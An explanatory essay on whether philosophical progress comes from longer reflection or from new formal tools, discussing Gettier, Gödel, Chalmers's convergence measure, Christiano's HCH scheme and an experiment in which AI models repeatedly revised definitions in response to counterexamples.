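# Whether philosophical progress comes from longer reflection or from new formal tools and discoveries

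## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophical progress is improvement in philosophy's answers, in its understanding of a subject, or in the concepts it works with. Philosophers disagree about how much progress there has been. A further question is where it comes from. People might have reached the same results simply by thinking for longer and arguing with more care, or they might first have needed something that thinking alone does not provide, such as a mathematical theory or an experimental finding.

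Many philosophers had taken knowledge to be justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described a man who has good evidence that a rival will get a job and that the rival has ten coins in his pocket. The man infers that whoever gets the job has ten coins in his pocket. He then gets the job himself, and happens to have ten coins too. His belief was true and justified, yet it seems wrong to say that he knew it. Plato could have followed every step of the argument, because it uses no new formal tools or discoveries.

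The other episode concerns formalism, the view that mathematics is the manipulation of symbols according to fixed rules. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of such rules leaves some true statement of arithmetic unprovable, if the rules cover ordinary arithmetic and a mechanical procedure can check their proofs. His proof required an exact concept of a formal system, which Plato did not have and logicians had worked out only in the previous half-century.

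David Chalmers (2015), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, mentions both Gettier and Gödel when he looks for philosophical arguments that nearly everyone in the field accepts. The contrast between them is not sharp, because Gödel ran no experiments and worked by thinking, as Gettier did. But Gödel used a formal tool that other people had already devised. A formal tool is a mathematical or logical system that lets someone state a question exactly and work on it. The answer therefore depends largely on whether enough reflection will produce conceptual innovation, which is the introduction of a concept that reasoners did not previously have or could not previously use.

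### Two positions

On one view, time, care and discussion would be enough for philosophical progress. Alex Zhu, writing outside academic philosophy, states this view bluntly in *Paul's Research Agenda FAQ* (2018), a guide to the work of the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano endorsed the guide as a reasonable account of his views. Zhu writes that all difficult and creative insights come from chains of smaller and easier ones. If that is right, an invention that looks like a leap is a series of ordinary steps that a sufficiently patient person could take one at a time.

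Chalmers defends a related but more cautious view. He holds that all truths, including philosophical ones, follow by reasoning alone from the fundamental empirical truths about nature and its laws. On this view, an ideal reasoner could answer many of the hardest philosophical questions, though people have so far failed to. But the reasoner in his thesis starts with those empirical truths, and an ideal reasoner is much more capable than an ordinary one given more time.

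The rival position is that the decisive steps come from tools and facts that reflection does not supply, and that without them people mostly refine the opinions they already hold. Supporters can point to logic, physics and psychology, where new methods helped to resolve questions once considered philosophical. They can also use the profession's own history as a crude test. The total hours philosophers work have grown enormously, and *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) notes that the long growth in output has not brought convergence on the big questions, meaning the traditional central ones such as free will, the mind and the basis of morality.

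The test is poor, for a reason the same paper gives. Specialists might each settle a small part of a big question and combine the results if they could rely on one another's findings, but philosophers are notoriously unwilling to do that. Ten thousand people who each check everything from the beginning have not pooled their time, so their failure to agree is weak evidence of what pooled time could achieve.

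### Three measures of progress

Whether longer reflection would have been enough for philosophical progress depends partly on what counts as progress. Dellsén, Lawler and Norton (2022) distinguish accounts that define it in terms of closeness to the truth, problem-solving, knowledge and understanding. The most important measures for asking where progress comes from are convergence on true answers, better understanding, and better concepts.

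Chalmers measures progress by convergence, though he grants that there are other measures. Convergence is the increase, over some period, in how far a community agrees on the true answers. By this standard, he finds philosophy well behind the hard sciences on the big questions. Convergence matters to him because he thinks a community cannot collectively know an answer if its experts are seriously divided over it, even if some members know it. Not everyone accepts that good philosophy should tend towards agreement. Grace Helton (2024) treats this expectation as a substantive assumption in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, whose title describes convergence as a defect.

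Understanding can grow while disagreement persists. In *What Is Philosophical Progress?*, Dellsén, Firing and colleagues (2024) propose that philosophy advances when it puts people in a position to understand more, meaning to represent the network of dependence relations between things more accurately or more completely. A philosopher who has absorbed Gettier's case sees that knowledge depends on some condition besides truth and good reasons, even if she and her colleagues never agree on what that condition is. Dellsén, Lawler and Norton, in *How Would Disagreement Undermine Progress*, accordingly find that even widespread and systematic disagreement is consistent with progress.

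Improvement in concepts has no equally developed definition. Roughly, a field's concepts improve when its members can draw a distinction, ask a question or consider a theory that they couldn't before. Dellsén, Firing and colleagues list new distinctions, questions and methods among philosophy's achievements, but they count them as progress because they improve understanding. That is reasonable as a general account, but anyone who wants to know where concepts come from has to track them separately, because two episodes can add equally to understanding while only one adds a concept.

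Gettier's and Gödel's results are such a pair. Both produced wide agreement that a particular view fails, and both improved understanding. Gettier used the notions of truth, belief and justification that his readers already had, whereas Gödel's readers had to learn new ones. Someone who measures progress only by convergence could cite Gettier as proof that argument is enough, but his result would hardly count as progress if only new concepts counted.

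The choice of measure can settle the dispute in advance. Dellsén and colleagues discuss Helen Beebee's proposal that philosophers make progress by finding out which sets of views are coherent, with no further question about which set is correct. If that is the goal, longer reflection is nearly all philosophers need. If progress means new concepts, arguments that use only old ones cannot count, whatever they establish. Using several measures avoids deciding the dispute this way, but Dellsén and colleagues point out that without a way to weigh one kind of achievement against another, nobody can say which of two episodes was the greater advance overall.

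### Humans consulting HCH

"More thinking time" is vague. A person who thought for ten thousand years would age, forget things and change character, so it is unclear whose opinion would result. Christiano faced a version of this problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. In *Capability Amplification* (2016) he explains why the obvious targets for a powerful system fail. Copying human behaviour is too modest, since people want systems that improve on human ability and judgment, and a simple goal such as keeping a bridge from falling leaves out nearly everything else they care about. Instead, he wanted an exact description of what a person would conclude after proper reflection.

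His answer was HCH, short for "Humans consulting HCH", which he first posted in January 2016 and republished as *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). In HCH, a person named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would if he had the same machine. When Hugh consults the machine, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Each copy works on one question for a fixed short time and is called a node.

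An example in *Capability Amplification*, slightly trimmed, makes a small tree. If each node has twenty seconds, it has time to recall a figure or compare two, but not to do everything at once.

```
Node 1: Which dissolves better in water, table salt or table sugar?
 ├─ Node 2: How much salt dissolves in a litre of water?   → 360 grams
 └─ Node 3: How much sugar dissolves in a litre of water?  → 2 kilograms
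Node 1, after reading both replies: sugar, about six times better
```

Node 1 receives the question and cannot answer it in the time allowed. It splits the question in two, a step called decomposition, and sends each part to a fresh copy. These copies, nodes 2 and 3, answer directly and return their results, which node 1 combines. If node 2 had lacked the figure, it could have sent out sub-questions of its own. Node 1 uses both figures without checking them, whereas philosophers decline to accept one another's results in this way.

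If Hugh always passes a question on to the machine unchanged, the result is an endless chain of copies in which nobody does any work. Vaniver, a reader commenting on Christiano's post, described a policy that avoids this, in which Hugh answers whatever he can and breaks up only what is too complicated. Given a mathematical conjecture, Hugh might see that he could prove it from lemmas A, B and C, and ask for a proof of each. The copy working on A might need three smaller lemmas first, and so on until some copy gets a lemma it can prove directly.

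An earlier essay of Christiano's, *Implementing Our Considered Judgment*, puts the same structure in mathematical form. Let *J* be a function that takes a question and returns an answer. Let *R*[*J*] be the function that describes what Hugh would answer, to each question, after a few days' work in which he may call on *J* as often as he likes. Then *J* represents Hugh's considered judgment if

*J* = *R*[*J*],

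that is, if giving Hugh access to these answers and letting him reflect further leaves the answers as they were. Christiano calls this a reflective equilibrium. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such *J* exists, provided that *J* may answer at random with set probabilities. It does not guarantee that there is only one, or that all of them are sensible. When questions lead back to themselves in a circle, Christiano concedes, bad solutions are possible and somebody has to do the work of ruling them out.

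Christiano called HCH the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", and added that it had plenty of problems. Its appeal is that it gives a procedure for reaching such a judgment, which other proposals only describe. *Epistemology of HCH* compares it with coherent extrapolated volition, an older idea that defines what a person truly wants as what they would want if they had all the facts, enough time and a clear view of their own biases. That definition doesn't explain how anyone would reach that state.

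HCH idealizes some things. The copies of Hugh are perfect and unlimited in number, and replies come back instantly, as if time stopped for each node while the nodes beneath it worked. Two severe limits are realistic. Each node has only a short working time, and each starts with what Hugh knew when the process began, so the copies do not specialize or gain long experience in the job. Christiano says of his earlier version that the same couple of days unfold again and again with a different question.

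A commenter on the HCH post asked what Christiano would expect from ten levels of copies, each with one day to work and ten questions to ask. Counting Hugh as the top level, the tree would have about 1.1 billion nodes and do some three million years of labour, though no copy would work for more than a day. Christiano guessed that such a tree might start without calculus and reach general relativity, but said that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that one day is too short even to become fluent in calculus.

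Christiano made his guess on the condition that the copies can use pointers. Pointers are a feature of strong HCH, where a node can return to a copy it consulted before, with that copy's train of thought intact, and can refer other copies to it. A node in the plain tree can pass on only what fits in its reply, but with pointers it can pass on a reference to a whole organized body of copies, so there is no limit to how much a message can convey. Zhu adds an external memory that all the copies can read and write, and observes that they could then carry out any computation. Zhu reports that most people use "HCH" to mean the plain tree, while Christiano had come to mean the strong version.

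### Impossible and merely costly

A system can fail to answer a question because the answer is beyond it, or because reaching the answer would take too many steps to be practical. Chess illustrates the second case. To find out whether White can force a win, Hugh asks, for each legal move, whether White wins from the resulting position. His copies do the same until they reach checkmates and draws, which they can recognize. Christiano points out that the answers would be perfect. The tree of questions would need far more nodes than there are atoms in the observable universe, but HCH could still do this in principle because it allows any number of copies.

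If Hugh does not know the weight of Mars, and knows nothing from which he could work it out, then no number of copies of him can work it out either. *Capability Amplification* calls this kind of barrier an obstruction. To amplify a question-answerer is to build a better one out of many calls to it, as node 1 does with nodes 2 and 3. An obstruction is a division of all possible question-answerers into a lower and an upper group such that no amount of amplifying moves a member of the lower group into the upper. Christiano's example is a person whose brain contains a random function. Someone reads him a string of ones and zeros, one digit per second, and he replies with a one or a zero that nobody can predict. If the whole procedure lasts *N* seconds, the copies cannot reproduce his replies to strings longer than *N* digits, however they organize themselves.

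A missing idea is a harder problem than a missing fact, because the materials may all be present and yet no node can put them together. Zhu treats this as a matter of time. Suppose a person with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years, and that with each drop of 20 points, a year's work takes 100 years. After three drops, a person with an IQ of 120 would need two billion years. The multiplication is correct, but the figures are stipulated, and each factor of 100 assumes that the slower thinker eventually succeeds. Someone who believes that certain ideas are beyond certain people will reject the first factor.

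Christiano does not think that more time helps every reasoner. In *Implementing Our Considered Judgment*, he writes that a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction, no matter how many copies of itself the child consulted. He suspects that adults have crossed a threshold, because they know to ask how they should approach a question and can make use of the answer in a few days. Chalmers cites Colin McGinn and Peter van Inwagen for the view that even adults are not intelligent enough to answer the big questions of philosophy. Christiano's later *Towards Formalizing Universality* leaves open whether large enough teams of people can carry out every kind of reasoning, or whether some kinds work but are beyond human understanding.

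The claim that more time would have been enough is therefore two claims. The first is about what reflection could reach with unlimited copies of the thinkers or billions of years, and it is false if there is even one thing reflection could never reach. The second is about what a few more decades of seminars would have produced, so a result that would take vastly longer counts against it as much as an impossible one. A person can consistently accept the first and reject the second by holding that patient thinkers could in principle have reached Gödel's theorem from the mathematics of Plato's day, but that in practice the work would have taken far longer than their lifetimes.

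## Questions that left philosophy for the sciences

Aristotle wrote about why stones fall and what the heavens are made of. Today physicists and astronomers answer these questions, and nearly every expert accepts their answers. Many questions that philosophers argued over for centuries now have agreed answers from other fields. If philosophical questions are usually answered this way, new methods deserve much of the credit, and reflection matters mainly because it helps produce them.

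### The departure view

Bertrand Russell gave a classic statement of this idea in *The Value of Philosophy*, the last chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). He wrote that a mathematician or a historian could list the established truths of the subject for as long as anyone would listen, while an honest philosopher would have to confess to much less. He argued that this was partly because people stop calling a subject philosophy as soon as definite knowledge about it becomes possible. His examples were astronomy, which was once part of philosophy, as Newton's title *The Mathematical Principles of Natural Philosophy* reflects, and the study of the mind, which had more recently become psychology. Russell called the questions that nobody can yet answer definitely the "residue".

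On the departure view, philosophy consists of the questions no discipline can yet answer, and a question leaves philosophy once there is a method for answering it. Russell thought this was only part of the truth. He expected that humans would never be able to answer some questions, such as whether the universe has a purpose, unless their intellectual powers became quite different.

J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher, saw philosophy as a source of new sciences. His lecture *Ifs and Cans* (1956) examines what people mean when they say that someone could have acted otherwise, mostly through fine points of grammar. At the end he wondered whether the work might belong to grammar as much as to philosophy. He compared philosophy to a sun that occasionally throws off a piece of itself, which cools into a planet, a science that makes steady progress. Mathematics and physics had formed this way long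 before, and mathematical logic in the previous century. Austin said that the only way to get rid of a part of philosophy was by "kicking it upstairs", and he hoped that philosophers, grammarians and other students of language would produce a science of language next.

Austin did not explain why philosophers should be any good at starting sciences. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory and AI safety, offers an explanation in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019). He describes philosophy as what people do with questions that confuse them or for which they have no other established method. He thinks it may work on every kind of problem, but it is painfully slow, and some problems still have no final solution after centuries. It therefore makes sense to use philosophy to find faster methods. People used it to work out how to do science, rather than settle each question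 about nature by philosophical argument, and they developed decision theory so that they would not have to philosophize about every hard choice.

### What left and what stayed

A question that leaves philosophy starts out so unclear that nobody can say what would count as answering it. Then someone finds a method that works on part of it. A reader commenting on Wei Dai's essay describes two ways this happens. A problem moves to mathematics once people can state it exactly and agree on axioms, and it moves to a science once they have a trusted way to check arguments about it, such as repeating an experiment. The people who use the method become a discipline with its own training and journals, while the parts of the question that the method can't answer stay in philosophy.

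The questions of how bodies move and what they are made of passed from philosophy to physics. Some questions about what physical theories mean have stayed open, and new ones have appeared. For example, physicists agree on how to calculate with quantum mechanics but not on what it describes, and Chalmers accepts that what it describes is a philosophical question with little convergence.

Psychology took over from philosophy the study of perception, memory and learning, which researchers could measure in a laboratory. In Chalmers's view, it has done little to settle the mind–body problem, the question of how conscious experience relates to the physical body. Suppose neuroscientists found that one pattern of brain activity occurs whenever a person feels pain. To conclude that pain is nothing more than this activity, they would need a further premise, that the activity doesn't merely cause a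 separate mental event. A dualist, who believes that the mind is something over and above the physical, can accept all the data and reject that premise. Chalmers thinks scientific results usually bear on big philosophical questions only with the help of such a bridging premise, which is often about as controversial as the conclusion.

Austin's forecast about linguistics was largely right. In the newspaper essay *Philosophy's True Home*, the philosopher Scott Soames (2016) recounts that between about 1945 and 1975 Rudolf Carnap, Saul Kripke, Richard Montague and David Kaplan related logic to linguistic meaning, which gave linguists a framework for studying meaning in every human language. Linguists can now work out in detail how the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its parts. But the question of what makes a word mean anything still belongs to philosophy, and so does the problem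 behind Austin's lecture, whether people can have free will if earlier events determine everything they do. In a 2009 survey of professional philosophers that Chalmers reports, 59 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that free will is compatible with determinism. Another 14 percent believed in free will but thought it incompatible with determinism, and 12 percent believed there is no free will.

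### How little the big questions have converged

Chalmers used the survey to support his thesis that philosophers have not collectively converged to the truth on the big questions of their field as much as hard scientists have on theirs over the same period. He counts the questions that were big at the start of the period, because people probably still disagree about the questions that are big at the end.

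The survey put thirty questions to about 2,000 philosophers at 99 leading departments, mostly in the English-speaking analytic tradition, and about 47 percent replied. Only one view, that the external world exists and people can know about it, had more than 80 percent support. The leading view had less than 60 percent support on 23 of the questions. Chalmers picks out eight of the thirty as big questions of the past, and a view passed 60 percent on only two of these, the external world and the existence of God.

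Chalmers acknowledges that these figures show disagreement at only one moment, and would have liked the same survey from 1809 and 1909 to show how it has changed. As a partial substitute, he compares two lists from the early twentieth century. One is the 23 problems David Hilbert set mathematicians in 1900. By Chalmers's count, published in 2015, they had clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven. The other list is the contents of Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy*. Philosophers had not reached universal agreement on any of its problems, and had come close on almost none. The comparison is rough, because Hilbert chose problems that he hoped mathematicians could solve and Russell was writing an introduction for beginners, but the choice of lists alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

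### The selection effect

Part of the apparent difference in progress between philosophy and the sciences could come from how people label questions. If philosophers in 1700 had a hundred open questions, and new methods settled forty of them over the next three centuries, those forty might now be counted as science. Someone who looked only at the remaining sixty would find no agreed answers and conclude that philosophers had settled nothing, even though forty of the original hundred now have answers. Any field would seem to make no progress if people assigned its questions to another field once they were solved.

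Chalmers calls the process disciplinary speciation and agrees that it explains something. He partly guards against it by counting the questions philosophy had at the start of the period, so a question that leaves later still counts. Physics had already separated from philosophy by 1809, but psychology, logic, linguistics and economics separated afterwards, so someone could credit philosophy with their successes. Chalmers replies that these fields resolved too small a share of the big questions of 1809 or 1909 to bring philosophy anywhere near the hard sciences. That share is an estimate, and nobody has counted the questions.

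Chalmers has a better objection, which is that the selection effect does not explain why particular questions remain unsettled. If pickers take every soft apple from a tree, that explains why all the apples left on it are hard, but not why any particular apple is hard. Similarly, relabelling settled questions as science explains why the questions still called philosophical are mostly unsettled, but not why free will and the mind–body problem are among them while the motion of the planets is not. Those questions must have some feature that makes them hard to settle with the available methods. Chalmers considers several candidates, including their distance from clear data and the limits of human psychology, and concludes that nobody yet has a full account.

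### Topics and questions

Daniel Stoljar, in *Is there Progress in Philosophy?* (2017), argues that pessimists have confused topics with questions. A topic such as the relation between mind and body lasts while the questions people ask about it change, and he argues that philosophers have answered a reasonable number of the earlier questions.

Stoljar's main example is Descartes, who argued in the seventeenth century that the mind cannot be material. Descartes identified matter with extension, the property of taking up space. Geometry gave him a clear understanding of extension, and he believed he understood thought just as clearly, so he concluded that the two were different. Later philosophers and scientists defined matter as whatever fills space, and what that is remains an open question. Descartes may have been right that extension alone cannot produce thought, but it no longer follows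 that matter cannot. Stoljar concludes that the mind–body problem as Descartes posed it is solved.

Stoljar finds the same pattern in David Hume's problem of induction. Hume asked how it can be rational to infer that all emeralds are green from the fact that all observed emeralds have been green. According to Stoljar, the problem assumes that such an inference is rational only if the premise guarantees the conclusion. Almost all philosophers now reject that assumption, since evidence can support a conclusion by making it probable. In both cases, people had accepted a limit on what could be true or reasonable, something familiar seemed to lie beyond it, and the solution was to give up the limit.

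Critics answer that the old problem returns in a new form. Stoljar replies that this happens in every field. A historian who explains the Second World War by the First may then be asked what caused the First, but has still made progress. Peter Slezak is not persuaded, and says in *Is there progress in philosophy?* that some controversies about the mind are essentially the same as they were in the seventeenth century.

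Chalmers and Stoljar disagree less than they seem to, because they divide up questions differently. To make surveys comparable, Chalmers suggests framing each big question as a choice between a few broad options, such as physicalism, roughly the view that everything is physical, and its denial. Stoljar treats the assumptions behind a question as part of the question. Descartes's question is therefore answered by Stoljar's standard but not by Chalmers's, since 57 percent of the philosophers in the 2009 survey favoured physicalism about the mind and 27 percent rejected it. Refuting Descartes's argument is progress in understanding, but it leaves open whether his conclusion was true, which is what most people who ask about the mind want to know.

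Questions that get answered often leave philosophy for a science, but Stoljar's examples count against the strict departure view because they were answered without leaving. In a later article for the Oxford University Press blog, he adds W. V. O. Quine's 1960 question of how words can have meanings if behaviour must determine what they mean and yet fails to do so. Philosophers of mind and cognitive scientists now agree that behaviour need not determine meaning, and no new discipline had to take over the question. Gettier's refutation of the old definition of knowledge also stayed in philosophy.

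### More sciences, more philosophy

Soames believes that philosophers will have more work as knowledge grows, although the departure view can suggest that they will eventually run out. He compares human knowledge to a ripple spreading from a pebble dropped in a pool. As the circle grows, so does its edge, where knowledge gives way to confusion about method and where philosophers work. He thinks they do best when enough is known to make an advance conceivable but nobody is yet clear how to make it.

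The geometry supports philosophy less than he implies. A circle of radius *r* has area π*r*² and circumference 2π*r*, so doubling the radius doubles the edge but quadruples the area. Philosophers would have more to do in every generation, but their work would make up a shrinking share of what people know.

Soames's historical examples support his case better than his image does. He credits Gottlob Frege, Russell, Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing with inventing symbolic logic and the theory of computation between 1879 and 1936, and Frank Ramsey, Carnap and Richard Jeffrey with decision theory. Hilary Putnam's proposal that a mental state is an internal cause that can take very different physical forms became part of cognitive psychology. Several of these people were at least as much mathematicians as philosophers, but Austin had expected philosophers to work jointly with others. The examples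 support Austin's picture of philosophers as people who develop methods, but they are weaker evidence about the big questions. Soames himself finds progress in ethics and political philosophy less impressive, though accelerating.

### What a group that only reflects could do

Suppose a group of able people had unlimited time to think and talk, but no laboratory and no news from outside. The departure view allows that they could make some progress. Logic and formal semantics came from people who were mostly thinking and writing, so the group might develop those fields if it could form the concepts they require. It might also work out how to run a controlled experiment. But it could not know the results, and physics and psychology depend on them. Many questions that have left philosophy in the real world would therefore always remain philosophical for this group.

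Wei Dai has imagined a group of the best philosophers and AI researchers working in a safe environment, free of time pressure and able to hand questions over to other reasoning processes. His account of philosophy makes it hard to say when even this group should stop. A proof ends the debate in mathematics, but a philosophical argument can always meet an objection that nobody had thought of, and perhaps no fixed number of rounds of argument would settle every question. He compares philosophy to a type of computer, described by Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can revise its output. The computer counts as solving a problem if it eventually stops revising and its last output is correct, but an observer can never tell whether the current output is the last.

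The comparison is generous to philosophy because it assumes that the revisions eventually settle on the right answer, and the survey figures show little sign of that so far. But it also shows how a question benefits from leaving philosophy, since a proof or a repeated experiment gives people both an answer and a reason to stop arguing about it. Without such a method, the group could reach the truth about free will in its first century and later argue itself out of it.

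## What sustained argument achieves without new tools

People could have found several influential arguments of twentieth-century philosophy just by thinking and talking, without a laboratory or new mathematics, and thinkers in earlier centuries had come close. These arguments are the best evidence that longer reflection is enough for philosophical progress.

### Counterexample and repair

A philosopher who defines a concept usually lists conditions that are each necessary, and together sufficient, for the concept to apply. A critic then looks for a counterexample, a case in which the conditions are met but the concept does not apply, or the reverse. The case can be imaginary because a definition has to hold in every possible case, so the critic does not need to observe anything. If the critic finds a counterexample, the philosopher revises the definition and the critic looks for another.

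Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, built his counterexamples from two assumptions. People can be justified in believing something false, and they are then also justified in believing whatever they correctly deduce from it. In his second case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Smith has no idea where Brown is, but he picks a city at random and deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones turns out to be driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona, so Smith's justified belief is true only by luck.

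Earlier examples confirm that Gettier needed no new input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001, revised January 2026) quotes a case similar to his from the Indian philosopher Dharmottara, who wrote in about 770. A thirsty traveller sees a mirage, walks to the spot and finds real water there under a rock. Peter of Mantua gave another such case in the fourteenth century, and Russell described a man who reads the right time from a stopped clock. Critics had a clearer target in 1963, because A. J. Ayer and Roderick Chisholm had recently published explicit definitions of knowledge. The encyclopedia describes the idea that philosophers once widely accepted the "traditional" definition as a convenient fiction, so Gettier overturned less of a consensus than people often suppose.

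The obvious repair was to add that the person must not have inferred the belief from anything false. This handles Smith's case, but not that of a man who sees a robot dog that looks exactly like a real one and believes there is a dog in the park. A real dog is hidden nearby, so he is right, and he inferred nothing because he simply looked. In 1981 Robert Nozick proposed that people know something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. The traveller fails this test, since he would have believed there was water even if there had been none. Kripke replied with the case of a driver in a county full of fake barns who happens to look at the only real one. If real barns are always red and fakes always green, the driver's belief that there is a red barn passes Nozick's test, but his belief that there is a barn may fail it, although both beliefs seem equally lucky.

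Philosophers did have a new formal tool for this later work. In 1973, David Lewis published an exact theory of "what would have happened if" statements, which evaluates them by looking at the possible worlds most like the actual one. Even with this theory, nobody has found a widely accepted definition of knowledge.

In 1994 Linda Zagzebski explained why attempts to repair the definition of knowledge as justified true belief kept failing. If a false belief could also meet the added condition, one can imagine a person who meets it and has good reasons for a false belief, then change the story so that the belief is true by luck. In her example, Mary sees her husband's brother in the living room and mistakes him for her husband, who happens to be in the room too. This method defeats a whole family of definitions, and Zagzebski found it by thinking about thirty years of failed repairs. It improved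 understanding without producing agreement on what knowledge is. Some philosophers, such as Timothy Williamson, have since argued that knowledge can't be defined in simpler terms. An older alternative, explication, replaces a vague concept with a more precise one instead of trying to define the original.

### Responsibility without alternatives

Before 1969, most philosophers on both sides of the free will debate accepted that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt then imagined a man named Black who wants Jones to perform some action and has the power to control Jones's brain. Black will step in only if he sees that Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems fully responsible, since Black played no part in what Jones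 did.

Frankfurt needed no new tool or finding either. Black's powers are imaginary. John Locke had used a similar story in the seventeenth century, about a man who happily stays in a room to talk to a friend, unaware that the door is locked. Locke was discussing what makes an action voluntary, and Frankfurt's contribution was to use this kind of story against a principle about responsibility.

Critics asked how Black could know in advance what Jones would decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, the story assumes determinism, and people who think determinism rules out responsibility will not agree that Jones is responsible. If the sign does not guarantee it, Jones could still have decided otherwise. Defenders have built more elaborate cases to escape this dilemma, and the dispute continues. But philosophers now ask separately whether determinism removes alternatives and whether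 it removes responsibility. John Martin Fischer, for example, holds that responsibility would survive determinism even if the ability to do otherwise did not. Argument alone made that position much easier to see and defend.

### Kripke's necessary truths

Kripke argued in lectures in 1970 that some truths are necessary even though people can learn them only from experience. Many philosophers had assumed that if something could not have been false, people could in principle know it by reasoning alone. Kripke's examples included the statement that Hesperus, the evening star, is Phosphorus, the morning star. Both are the planet Venus, and it took observation to find that out. The argument that this truth is necessary is short:

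1. Everything is necessarily identical to itself, so Hesperus is necessarily identical to Hesperus.
2. If Hesperus is Phosphorus, then whatever is true of Hesperus is true of Phosphorus.
3. So if Hesperus is Phosphorus, then Phosphorus is necessarily identical to Hesperus.

In modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, □ means "necessarily". The first step is □(*x* = *x*) for every *x*, and the conclusion is that if *x* = *y*, then □(*x* = *y*). Ruth Barcan Marcus had proved a version of this in a formal system in 1947. Kripke had worked out much of the mathematics of possible worlds used to interpret such systems, and he later wrote that the ideas in his lectures grew out of that work.

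The only empirical input was a piece of ancient astronomy. The formal tool's contribution is harder to determine. The three steps above use ordinary words, Kripke's lectures contain few symbols, and Leibniz had both the idea of possible worlds and the principle in the second step by about 1700. But Quine had argued for years that it makes no sense to call something necessarily true of an object regardless of how people describe it, and possible-worlds mathematics gave such statements a precise meaning. Philosophers probably needed modal logic to find the argument when they did and to trust it, though not to state it. Kripke's case therefore suggests that unlimited reflection could have reached the result without the tool, but that a few more decades of discussion would not have.

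### Reflective equilibrium

In counterexample and repair, philosophers usually treat the verdict on a case as fixed and change the definition to fit. In reflective equilibrium, the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, either can change. John Rawls set out the method in 1971, and Knight, in *Reflective Equilibrium*, describes it as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgments. A person starts with her considered judgments, the ones she makes when she is well informed and calm and has nothing to gain. She looks for general principles that fit and explain them, and where the two conflict, she revises one or the other until they agree.

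Suppose a philosopher believes that people should always do whatever produces the most happiness. She considers a sheriff who can prevent a deadly riot by framing an innocent man. If she is sure that the sheriff must not do it, she has to change her principle, perhaps so that it judges general rules instead of single acts. If she finds the principle more convincing than her judgment that framing the man is wrong, she can give up that judgment.

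In the narrow version of reflective equilibrium, a person only makes the opinions she began with more consistent. The wide version, which Rawls favoured, also requires her to consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from other fields, such as psychology and economics, so she may end up with very different views. Anyone can use the method without a new tool, but the wide version draws on discoveries in other fields, and someone using it in 1700 would have had less to work with than someone using it today.

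The method can also leave people as divided as before. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) models a community whose members are all guaranteed to reach an equilibrium individually. Even under many constraints on how members deliberated, convergence on a small number of equilibria was surprisingly hard to achieve. This result depends on the model's assumptions, but it fits the divided opinions in the 2009 survey. Christiano's equation *J* = *R*[*J*] could have the same problem, because it too may have several solutions.

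### The Counterexample Game

Nobody has run a controlled experiment on what philosophers achieve by repeating these methods for years. The closest test used AI models. *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) began with short definitions of 20 concepts, ten nouns such as *friend* and ten verbs such as *lie*, written by Drucker, a philosopher. In each of 50 rounds, a language model produced a counterexample and another revised the definition to deal with it. The program picked GPT-5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 2.0 Flash at random for each step. In half of the 120 chains of revisions, it gave the model all the earlier definitions and counterexamples, and in the other half only what the model needed for the current step.

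| Measure | At the start | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of definition | 11 words | 95 words |
| Conciseness, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| Valid counterexamples | 48% | 9% |

The definitions became slightly more accurate over the first two rounds and then stopped improving. They grew mainly by adding special cases. Memory did not help, since 16.7 percent of counterexamples were valid in chains with a full history and 18.0 percent in chains without one.

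In later rounds, the models were probably repairing faults that did not exist. The fall in valid counterexamples could have meant that the definitions were improving and had fewer faults to find, but accuracy had levelled off. In separate ten-round chains, with the more capable Claude Opus 4.5 in both roles, some definitions repeatedly gained and lost the same requirement. The requirement that an expert understand principles, and not only know facts, appeared and disappeared about four times per chain.

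Claude Opus 4.5 also did most of the judging. As a check, Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students judged 60 counterexamples from its chains. Everyone agreed that a stressed professional poker player refutes the definition of a game as an activity done for fun. But the human judges accepted only 32 percent of the counterexamples on average, while Opus accepted 60 percent, so the reported rates of valid counterexamples are probably too high. The human judges also agreed only modestly with one another.

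Newer models have replaced all of those tested, so the results may not hold for current ones. Drucker and Mahowald contrast the results with those of human philosophers, who have improved their analyses over long periods, for example of causation. They did not have people play the game under the same conditions, so they cannot tell whether the difference comes from the players or the rules. The rules did not let the models switch to a different concept, which excluded explication, and no step asked them why the repairs kept failing, as Zagzebski had asked about knowledge. The experiment is therefore better evidence about repeating two moves than about reflection in general.

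### Agreement about arguments

People who disagree about a conclusion can still agree on which arguments are good. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 951 critiques of 442 positions in ethics, decision theory, politics and other fields. Raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on qualities such as whether it attacked a central claim, how far it refuted that claim and how clear it was, and then gave it an overall score.

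One argument is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters scored this critique at or near zero because the premise only reports what someone believes. According to another, the hidden moral claim is in the second premise, since calling all her beliefs true means endorsing her moral ones. The same raters scored this critique 0.95 or higher.

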